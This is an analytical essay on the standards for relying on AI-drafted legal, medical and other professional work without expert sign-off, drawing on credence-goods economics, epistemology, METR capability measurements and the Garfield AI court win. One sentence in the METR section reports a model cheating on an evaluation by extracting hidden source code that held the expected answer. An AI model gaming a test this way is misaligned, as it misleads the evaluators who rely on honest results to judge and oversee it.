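# Standards for trusting AI-produced professional work without expert review

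## What professional review does and what it means to go without it

Expert review means that someone qualified to do the work examines it and can correct or reject it. For example, a partner in a law firm reads a junior's contract before it goes to the client, a pharmacist checks a prescription, programmers read each other's code, and referees go through a proof. Review is called sign-off when an expert reviews every item before anyone uses it and a named person takes responsibility for it.

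Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce contracts, prescriptions, reports, code and proofs. People use some of this work even though no qualified person has fully checked it.

### Services that the client cannot judge

Suppose a woman pays a lawyer to draft her will. If the lawyer leaves out a clause that her family circumstances call for, the document will still look like a will, and she won't be able to tell from reading it that anything is missing. Her heirs may discover the omission years later, or they may blame the law for the bad result. Similarly, a patient who recovers after a course of tablets does not know whether the tablets cured him or whether he would have recovered anyway.

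Economists call such services credence goods, a term that Darby and Karni added to an older classification in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the other categories with petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect before paying, and wine, which they learn about by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge it even after consuming it, because she never knew what she needed. At best she can observe whether the problem has gone away.

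Three things can then go wrong, which *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates with a leaking car cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only the gasket when the whole cooler is broken, overtreats by fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler. These problems are not rare. In a Swiss field experiment that the paper reviews, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In an Indian study of life insurance, agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time.

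Experts seem to act differently when the client is knowledgeable. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

This theory needs one adjustment before it fits work by language models. It describes a seller who knows the right answer and profits from giving a different one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expressly set aside cases where experts differ in ability or where nobody can observe how much effort went into the diagnosis, because they consider these problems less specific to credence goods. With a language model, these are most of the problem. The model doesn't profit from recommending an unnecessary crown, but it may be wrong, and possibly nobody involved will know. The client still can't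 judge the work, but the economists' assumption that the seller knows more than the client no longer holds.

### What stands in for the client's judgement

Societies have built several substitutes for the judgement that clients lack, and they work in quite different ways.

Licensing moves the judgement to an examining body, which assesses the person once. A licence is evidence that its holder passed the examinations and has something to lose, but not that any particular contract she drafted is sound. With sign-off, a qualified person reviews the contract itself and can block it.

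A second opinion also checks the individual item, but the client has to think of asking for one and pay for a second diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe models in which the market as a whole wastes money on repeated searches and diagnoses.

Liability makes the expert pay when the work fails. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market removes the expert's incentive to cheat under three conditions: customers are alike in the respects that matter, expert and customer are in effect committed to going ahead once the diagnosis is made, and either liability holds or the customer can verify which service the expert performed. Liability rules out undertreatment more or less by definition. It does not directly prevent overtreatment or overcharging, but under liability the prices of different services tend to converge, and an expert who earns the same for replacing a gasket as for replacing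 a cooler has no reason to lie about which one the car needs.

Liability works only if someone can prove to a court that the result was bad. That is easy with a car that still leaks after a repair, but hard with a will whose missing clause matters only after a death.

Reputation has a similar weakness. It pools the experience of past clients, so it reflects only what those clients could notice. A thousand satisfied users of a legal drafting tool are good evidence that the tool is quick and pleasant to use, but most of them can't judge any better than a new customer whether its contracts will hold up in court.

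Other institutions address the expert's motives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the Hippocratic Oath, warranties, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which stops whoever prescribes a drug from profiting from its sale. These do little about honest mistakes, which are the main worry here. A client who goes without sign-off therefore loses the only safeguard that examines each item before use without her having to ask.

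### Four ways of going without

"Without expert review" can describe four arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

In retrospective review, experts examine the items after people have used them. In a spot check, they examine only a sample. In a machine check, a program examines the work. It may be a simple program that looks up every citation in a database or a second language model that reads the first one's draft. With no check, the work goes straight from the model to the person who relies on it. Strictly, only the last two involve no expert, but all four give up expert sign-off, the step people want to skip. Utah's pilot programs for AI prescribing withdraw sign-off in stages.

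In a hypothetical case, a firm's AI system drafts 1,000 tenancy agreements, and 50 of them contain a serious error, an error rate of 5%. The firm's lawyers find 80% of the errors in whatever they read, which is their detection rate.

- Under sign-off, the lawyers stop 40 of the bad agreements and let 10 through.
- Under retrospective review of every agreement, they find the same 40, but tenants and landlords have already signed all 50. What the review is worth depends on whether anyone can still undo the damage.
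- Under a spot check of 100 agreements before use, the sample holds about 5 bad ones and the lawyers catch about 4, so some 46 go out. The firm does learn its approximate error rate, provided it remembers that its lawyers miss things.
- Under a machine check, everything depends on what kind of errors the 50 are. A program might catch every citation to a statute that does not exist and not one missing clause.
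- With no check, all 50 go out and the firm learns nothing.

A spot check is therefore a poor way to stop errors, but a decent way to estimate how common they are. Many people already mix the arrangements according to the stakes. In *AI Output*, a post on the Institute of Internal Auditors' blog, Hom (2026) describes giving a summary of a team discussion a quick look, but carefully reviewing by hand, "every single time", anything bound for a stakeholder or a final audit report.

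### Three kinds of error

Which arrangement is good enough depends a great deal on what there is to find.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is an invented source, quotation or fact presented as real. The best-known examples are court filings with made-up citations. Fabrication is embarrassing but easy to detect, since anyone with access to the right database, even a client, can look for the cited case and fail to find it.

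Misstatements of real sources take more work to detect than invented sources. Hom warns that sources may not exist or may not support what the model claims, but a search can catch only the first problem. When a draft misstates a real judgment, a lookup will confirm that the judgment exists and the page number is correct. Somebody has to read and understand the judgment to discover that the court held something narrower than the draft claims, or the opposite.

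An omission is something the work needed but lacks, such as a limitation period nobody mentioned, a drug interaction missing from the advice, or a test that the code never runs. Because there is no sentence to check, the reviewer has to know what a complete answer would contain, which comes close to doing the work again. Omission is also the error most like undertreatment, and the client is the person least likely to notice it because noticing it takes the same knowledge.

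Some errors don't fit these categories well. Hearn (2026), in *Using AI with confidence*, written for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, warns of outdated information, where the model accurately reports a rule that has since changed. One can class that as an omission of the later change. Hom also lists wrong totals and date calculations, which can be checked in a spreadsheet.

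Readers used to have a rough defence against all of this because they could judge work by its polish. A human drafter who kept her defined terms consistent and cited to the page had usually spent hours with the material, so polish was some evidence of care, and a supervising partner knew to read more closely where the prose was sloppy. A language model produces the same polish in seconds whether or not the content is right. Hearn notes that fabricated material often arrives "with complete confidence", and Hom notes that wrong answers come as confidently as right ones. Polish therefore no longer helps experts find likely errors, and clients have lost the only clue they could read without training.

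### Half the time, and reliably

This is urgent because the models are good enough to tempt people to skip the review. Yet the best-known measure of their ability is based on a success rate too low for clients to accept from a lawyer.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which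 it is 80%. A horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, measured in human working time, and not how long the model runs.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours of skilled human work. Its 80% horizon was about 3 hours, although Naam gives it as 4 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least four or five, and an 80% success rate would still be dreadful for a pharmacist.

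METR publishes no figure for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate can be made by extending the fitted curve, in which success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. If the AI succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of 3 or 4 hours, the curve reaches 99% at roughly 4 to 10 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and it should carry little weight beyond its order of magnitude. But it suggests that the tasks an AI can be trusted to do without review may be far shorter than the two-day tasks it completes half the time.

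The failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours. According to METR, an agent running it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails, and a client cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

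A programmer with a good set of tests can make excellent use of a model that succeeds half the time, because she can throw away the failures and keep the rest. The 50% horizon is the relevant number for her. A client buying a credence good cannot tell a success from a failure and has to keep everything, so she needs to know the longest task that the model almost never gets wrong.

All these figures come from software-type tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Data from real workplaces are consistent with this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the success rate of its agents at 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.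 Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Naam calculates from such data that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. He is a commentator arguing a case, and METR's figures are longer partly because it times people who are new to a project, while an insider would finish sooner. But that alone can't explain a gap between hours and minutes.

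The newest measurement is METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Legal advice and diagnosis call for more judgement than most coding does.

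The problem may disappear as models improve. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. If that pace holds, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours within eight to ten months of the May figure, and the 99% horizon would do so in somewhat over two years, by the same rough arithmetic as before. But a client would still need a way to know when models had become reliable enough for her kind of work, and better models do not automatically make that easier to find out. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

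A model's capability does not settle whether anyone should rely on its unreviewed work. An expert who signs off on a contract gives the client a reason to rely on it that she could not have produced herself. If no expert reviews the contract, what other evidence could give her such a reason?

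## What justifies relying on work one cannot judge

People rely every day on work they can't judge, and philosophers have long asked when this is reasonable. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends the practice. Suppose a cardiologist has good evidence that her patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient lacks this evidence but has good reason to think she has it. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for him to believe his heartbeat is harmless, even if he has done none of the research, could never learn to do it, can't tell whether her evidence is strong and wouldn't understand it if she explained it.

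Hardwig defends relying on work one cannot judge mainly because requiring everyone to have their own evidence leads to a paradox. A complex society knows far more than any one member could verify, so under that requirement people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts also rely on each other. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his heartbeat and diagnoses himself will probably end up with a cruder opinion than his doctor's.

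This argument holds only if somebody has done the necessary inquiry. The patient has reason to believe that the cardiologist did, and Hardwig notes that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If a lawyer passes on a will that a language model drafted and nobody read, the chain ends with the model. The will's text reveals little about what inquiry, if any, produced it. A log may show that the system opened the relevant statute, which helps somewhat, but not that it applied the statute correctly.

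Hardwig also observes that a layperson who mistakenly picks a lesser expert over a greater one still does better than by relying on himself. Many people who use a model to draft a will would otherwise have written it themselves, but Hardwig's observation applies to them only if the model is an expert, and they need evidence of that.

Hardwig does not count the patient's reasons for trusting the cardiologist as evidence about his heart. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this view and counts a good reason to trust an expert as evidence in its own right. Either way, the patient needs a good reason to trust his source.

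### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree could find a reason to trust one over the other, when she knows too little to settle the matter herself. She might consider five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, and these kinds of evidence work very differently when the supposed expert is a language model.

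Arguments help a novice least, because she can't check most of an expert's premises without expertise. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how experts debate: if one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because coached witnesses give them too. This warning also applies to language models, which will smoothly defend either side on request.

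Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this problem, because the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate after-the-fact explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. But clinicians can compare an explanation with their medical knowledge, while a client can check only the ordinary facts in it. She would notice, for example, if her draft will assumed she had two children when she has three.

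Agreement seems more promising, since a client can easily put the same question to several models. Goldman shows why this may be worth nothing. Let H be the claim in question, X the event that one expert believes it and Y the event that another does. The two opinions together multiply the odds of H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The first fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion, and the second is what the second expert's opinion adds. If the second expert always repeats the first, the second fraction is 1 and his opinion adds nothing. The same is true if he follows her only 80% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

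Suppose a client thinks it equally likely that a clause in her will is valid or invalid. A model approves 90% of valid clauses and 30% of invalid ones, so its approval raises the odds that the clause is valid to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Approval from a second, independent model with the same error rates would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Approval from a model that copies the first would leave the probability at 75%.

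A second run of the same model is probably little better than a copy of the first, at least on hard tasks. METR's agents running GPT-5 failed every attempt at some tasks. Models from different companies may be more independent, but they learn from overlapping text, so a client shouldn't assume their errors are unrelated. According to Goldman, a second opinion adds weight if whoever gives it could have noticed the error the first one missed. Even a simple citation lookup meets that condition for invented court cases.

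Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts of their field. They can infer more than they test, because the candidate has trained with established experts and has presumably acquired similar knowledge and methods. That inference is shaky even for humans, and Goldman cites research that casts serious doubt on the expertise of credentialed mental health professionals. It is much weaker for a language model, which acquires its abilities in a completely different way from a law student. If the model passes a law exam, nobody can assume that it also has the other skills that usually accompany a pass. Examiners would need to test it on the task the client wants done.

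The relevant interests are the vendor's, since it wants to sell the model. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Although such figures can't show whether a particular will is sound, they are a good reason to discount a vendor's account of its own product, especially if nobody outside the company can inspect the test.

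Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even if they can't judge an answer when it is given, because many answers become easy to check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A car owner who could never have found the fault can see that the car now runs. There are so many wrong ways to repair a car that a mechanic who keeps fixing them is unlikely to be succeeding by luck.

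In one respect, language models are easier to assess by track record than people are. A tester can give a model a thousand old cases in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a lawyer. But with credence goods, the answer often never becomes easy to check, so a client has a track record to rely on only if someone with the right expertise has scored the work or followed up the cases and published the results.

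Goldman calls his conclusions "decidedly mixed", and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is even more pessimistic about attempts to solve his problem. His problem also differs from the client's, because he wants to know which of two sources deserves more trust, while the client has one draft and needs to know whether it is good enough to use. Knowing which of two drafts is better would not settle that, since both may be bad.

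### Reliable processes

Goldman's older theory, process reliabilism, is closer to what the client needs. He proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. He compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A reliable machine that has made one good cup will probably make another, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

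Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for any human to follow. In their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody can follow how it got there. They are stricter than Goldman in one way. He did not ask believers to show that their process is reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods by which they establish reliability. They describe four sources of such reasons:

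- Verification checks that the program solves the underlying mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- In robustness analysis, researchers build several models on different assumptions and look for results that all of them share. One team compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They agreed closely on when it would peak, but differed by 5–10% on how many people would be infected.
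- Techniques have a history of successes and failures in earlier simulations.
- Experts choose the assumptions and know what range of results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own.

Validation carries over to language models fairly easily, because testers can compare a model's drafts with drafts that experts consider correct. Verification mostly does not, because nobody has a mathematical specification of a well-drafted will. Robustness analysis is less reliable because different models make the same mistakes. Experts are still necessary, but instead of reading every will, they design the tests, decide what counts as an error and judge whether the results are good enough.

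Philosophers have since applied the approach beyond simulations. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) uses it to defend medical AI whose workings doctors cannot inspect, and Durán extends it to a broader range of algorithms in a later chapter.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that medicine can hardly demand explanations from a machine when it often lacks them for its own treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they still aren't sure why it stabilises mood. He also complains that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods.

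Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm, too. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial, in which people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, because cancer and death were more common among those taking the supplements. In both cases, researchers discovered the mistake only by counting what happened to patients.

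This argument supports using a system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, after trials that compare it with existing care, and with regular audits afterwards. In a well-known example of why the task matters, a neural network that learned to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as relatively safe. This was correct in the hospitals' data because doctors typically sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the same predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have sent home some of the patients who needed it most.

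Critics of the argument point out that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if doctors interpret it properly and act on it. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health. This is a good reason to measure patients' health as well as the system's accuracy, but it doesn't show that an explanation can replace either measurement.

### Old records and new work

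Every aspirin tablet contains the same drug, whereas a language model writes a new text for each request and its vendor may replace the model. A good record applies only to one version of a model doing one kind of task. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method that has succeeded in one domain may be unreliable in another, though they expect a simulation to eventually stop changing.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had a record of working properly, but only on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that part of the software could store. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket began to break up and destroyed itself.

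Users can answer much of this objection by treating a test result as valid only for a named version of the model and a defined task, such as drafting standard tenancy agreements under English law. This is expensive, since someone has to repeat the test after every update. Users also have to know about the updates, and a client who uses the model through another company's product may not.

A system with a good record can also make rare but disastrous errors. Durán sets out an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that one sufficiently serious error can justify withdrawing trust even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's example is a face recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at a crime scene. He accepts the challenge but keeps the reliabilist approach. He argues that such an error occurs because one of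 the grounds for trusting the system was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out when users should suspend, revise or override their assessment of it. Formal verification of the reused software would have caught the Ariane 5 error.

Durán's reply explains what to do after a disaster better than it explains how to know beforehand that the grounds for trust are complete. But every form of trust has that problem, including trust in human experts. Humphreys argues more convincingly that an error rate is of little use until one knows how serious the errors are.

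A different objection is that reliability isn't enough for trust. People rely on an alarm clock without trusting it the way they trust a friend, who can owe them an explanation or an apology. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI systems challenge a widely accepted view of science, in which knowledge depends on networks of trust between people. If nobody in the network can vouch for a result, it is unclear whom the others are trusting.

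One reply is that the client may not need to trust the model in this sense, as long as she has good evidence that it is reliable and some person or firm is accountable for using it. That person or firm can take responsibility for choosing the model without having read each will, but can then defend the choice only with the evidence of its reliability. Accountability gives them a motive to collect that evidence and may bring the client compensation, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

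### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science discuss how much evidence is enough under the name of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he would require much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

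Heather Douglas extended the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists face the same choice well before they accept a conclusion, for instance when they set a threshold for statistical significance or classify a borderline sample. In her main example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours caused by dioxin. People who test language models make such choices when they decide whether an awkward clause is an error. A tester who wants to avoid harm will count more borderline clauses as errors than one who wants to avoid rejecting useful tools.

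No single accuracy figure makes a model safe to use without review. A 2% error rate may be fine for meeting summaries but dangerous for heart drug doses. Demanding more evidence can also do harm, because people who can't afford a lawyer may go without a will while they wait for better tests.

### When review pays for itself

Where the losses are mainly financial, this reasoning can be turned into a rule. Let p be the error rate, d the reviewers' detection rate, L the loss from an error that reaches the client and C the cost of reviewing one item. Without review, the expected loss per item is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewers miss some errors, but the review itself costs C. Review therefore pays when

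p × d × L > C

Suppose that 2% of a firm's AI-drafted contracts contain a serious error, that each error costs $10,000 and that reviewing a contract costs $100. If reviewers find 60% of the errors, each review prevents an expected loss of $120, for a net gain of $20. If they find only 30%, it prevents $60, for a net loss of $40. Review saves money only if reviewers find more than 50% of the errors, so the choice depends on measuring their detection rate.

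The rule makes several simplifying assumptions, such as that reviewers never spoil a sound contract. It can also mislead if one feeds it averages. Suppose the 2% consists of two kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Error rate | Detection rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 1.5% | 90% | $2,000 | $27 |
| Missing clause | 0.5% | 20% | $34,000 | $34 |

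A review prevents an average loss of only $61, less than the review costs, because the reviewers mostly find errors that cause small losses. An estimate based on the averages would be $145, since the average loss is still $10,000 and the average detection rate is 72.5%. The firm would do better to use a program to catch invented citations and pay its lawyers to look for missing clauses.

The rule also doesn't show that unreviewed work is safe. It compares using the contracts with and without review, and leaves out the option of not using them. With the original figures, an unreviewed contract has an expected loss of $200, however bad the reviewers are. If the contract is worth less than that to the client, she shouldn't use it unreviewed, even though a review with a 30% detection rate would cost her more than it saved.

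The losses may also fall on someone else. If the firm bears only a fifth of the cost of an error, it loses $2,000 instead of $10,000. At a detection rate of 60%, a review then saves the firm $24 on average, so the firm will skip a review that would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. Legal liability can shift some of the loss back to the firm.

Correlated errors cause a subtler problem. Suppose a model drafts 100,000 contracts for many different firms, and each has a 2% chance of being bad. If the errors are independent, about 2,000 contracts will be bad, and courts and insurers can deal with them one at a time. At the other extreme, there is a 2% chance that the model puts the same invalid clause into every contract. The expected number of bad contracts is still 2,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000, and if it is 100,000, losses will be $1 billion or more.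 Review is also worth more in this case, because a lawyer who finds the clause can warn every other user, but no single firm counts that benefit when it decides whether to pay for a review.

The most basic difficulty is that p is usually unknown. A firm that already reviews everything can partly get around this. If its reviewers find a serious error in 1.2% of contracts, that figure is p × d, and the rule uses only the product. But once the firm stops reviewing, it won't notice if the figure changes. A firm that has never reviewed anything has no figure to start from. At a detection rate of 60%, review breaks even when p is about 1.7%, so the firm has to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. A short run of good results isn't enough for this, because even if 3% of contracts are bad, there is a 40% chance that the first 30 will all be fine. Auditors have methods for putting an upper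 limit on an unknown error rate, but people who argue for skipping review often just describe a case that went well, which is much weaker evidence.

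## What success stories can show

In June 2026, newspapers reported that an AI lawyer had won a case in an English court. The client was Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant who said that a hospitality business owed her £7,000 in fees. Her law firm, Garfield AI, uses an AI system to help people recover debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025 on several conditions. According to the Law Society Gazette, one is that the system must not propose case law.

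According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the system drafted the claimant's first formal demand for payment, the document setting out her claim, her response to a counterclaim, a questionnaire for the court and four witness statements, and prepared the bundle of documents for the trial. She then chose a junior barrister, Dominic Li, from a list that the firm's founder, Philip Young, had obtained from a set of barristers he knew. Li argued the case at Wandsworth County Court in a three-hour trial, which took place on 14 May according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). The judge awarded her the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, while the defendant had hired both a solicitor and a barrister.

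Daniel Long, Young's co-founder, called the win "an important proof point". Mark Lewis, a lawyer at another firm, told Computer Weekly that it showed the AI "works as it should" when people use it properly. Both drew a general conclusion from a success report, an account of one or a few cases that went well, with no count of those that did not.

### Who did the work

Camal Taquidir may have had expert review. Legal Cheek's *Robot triumphs at Wandsworth CC* reports that Garfield won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work". But in April, a month before the trial, Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checks any document a language model has drafted before the firm issues it. When the firm launched in 2025, he was checking everything himself, and Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* reports that he planned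 to move to checking samples over time. If the firm followed the practice he described in April, a lawyer signed off the papers, and the win is evidence about AI drafting with a lawyer's review.

The barrister's contribution also matters. The case depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms, so the judge had to decide which witnesses to believe. Li found the papers a solid foundation for his cross-examination, but said this was "not a case that could be won on paper", according to The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026). The title of PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* omits Li and understates the cost. The Lawyer Portal (2026) notes that the £400 did not include disbursements, and that the court charges £455 to issue a claim of this size.

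The court's judgment has not been reported (Slaughter and May, 2026), so outsiders can't look up what the judge thought of the documents. Young takes encouragement from her silence. He told Legal Futures that Garfield's name was all over the papers, and that the judge and the other side's lawyers had scrutinised them without comment. This is some evidence that the documents were sound, since the defendant's lawyers had good reason to attack a bad one. But they had no reason to point out an omission that helped their client, such as a useful email that nobody thought to put in the bundle.

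### How much one win proves

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a legal drafting tool is good or poor. To give these words a meaning, let claimants who use a good tool win 80% of their trials and claimants who use a poor one win 50%. These figures are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Garfield. If she picks one trial at random and the claimant wins it, the odds that the tool is good are multiplied by

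0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

The probability that the tool is good therefore rises from 50% to about 62%.

This assumes that she would have heard about the trial even if the claimant had lost. Suppose instead that the public hears only of wins. The news that a tool has won a trial then means only that it has won at least one, and the more trials it has had, the less this proves:

| Trials so far | Chance of at least one win, good tool | Chance of at least one win, poor tool | Odds multiplied by |
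|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 96% | 75% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 96.9% | 1.03 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 1.001 |

After ten trials, almost any tool will have a win to announce, so the announcement tells the public practically nothing.

A first win can even count against a tool if losses came before it. Each loss multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. One loss followed by a win would multiply the odds by 0.64, so someone who knew about both results should think the tool more likely poor than good. Garfield may well have had no earlier trials, but describing a win as its first doesn't rule out earlier losses.

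Even 1.6 is probably too high, because it assumes that the tool strongly affects who wins. A claimant with a strong case and a capable barrister might win 80% of the time with good papers and 70% with mediocre ones. One win would then multiply the odds by only 1.14.

### The missing denominator

The public needs to know the total number of cases from which the reported successes came. Garfield has published two totals. According to Legal Futures, users have started more than 600 claims, ranging from about £30 to £10,000, and in just over a year the firm has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000.

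These totals don't give a success rate, which depends on how much users claimed. If the average claim was £1,000, users sought about £600,000 and the firm recovered or resolved more than four fifths of it. If the average was £5,000, they sought £3 million and the firm recovered or resolved about a sixth. Some claims may also still be open. "Resolved" is vague too, since a claim might be resolved for much less than its full value. Several outlets dropped the word, including the Law Society Gazette and Legal Cheek, which both reported that the firm had recovered the whole half million.

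Several things are missing from the totals:

- Losses: the number of claims that users lost, abandoned or could not collect after winning.
- Settlements: PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that most of the firm's cases settled before a court ruling. A creditor who is owed £7,000 and accepts £3,000 has settled, and whether she did well depends on how strong her claim was.
- Errors: how many drafts contained a mistake, how serious it was and who caught it.
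- A comparison: what similar creditors recover if they hire a solicitor, send a standard letter or write their own.

The comparison is especially important for debts, because some debtors pay as soon as they receive anything that looks official. In a Garfield AI podcast, Young describes a user who expected to have to go to court over a debt of about £7,000. The user spent four minutes on the platform and paid £7.50 plus tax for a letter, and the debtor paid within weeks. That is a good result, but a template letter from a library book might have achieved it too.

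### How cases become stories

Young calls this debt the firm's "crown jewel" for efficiency, which means it is the best case he has. The best of 600 cases will usually look impressive even if the typical case is mediocre. This can mislead readers without anyone being dishonest, because firms naturally talk about their best results and journalists naturally print them.

The same selection occurs at earlier stages. Young says in the podcast that new users try the system on a few debts and then, once they're pleased, add many more. Disappointed users presumably leave, so satisfied users will account for a disproportionate share of the claims. Selection can also make the firm's results look worse. Debtors who accept that they owe the money rarely go to trial, so the cases that do are probably harder than average. PYMNTS reports that Camal Taquidir's case went to trial only because the defendant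 brought a counterclaim. Without a full count, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the stories suggest.

The people who told this story also had an interest in it. The Law Society Gazette notes that almost all the business press coverage followed up the firm's own announcement. Li's chambers, One Essex Court, also publicised the win. Li's opinion is the most useful part of the coverage because he is a qualified lawyer who worked with the documents. According to Legal Cheek, he called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". But the firm had given him the case and might give him others.

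Someone with a stake in a success story may tell it truthfully. But Garfield would have announced a win whether its system was good or poor, and presumably would not have announced a loss. Its announcement adds nothing to what the underlying event already showed, like the second expert in Goldman's formula who always repeats the first. If the firm had promised before the trial to publish the result either way, the win would have been worth the full 1.6.

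### Good results from bad work

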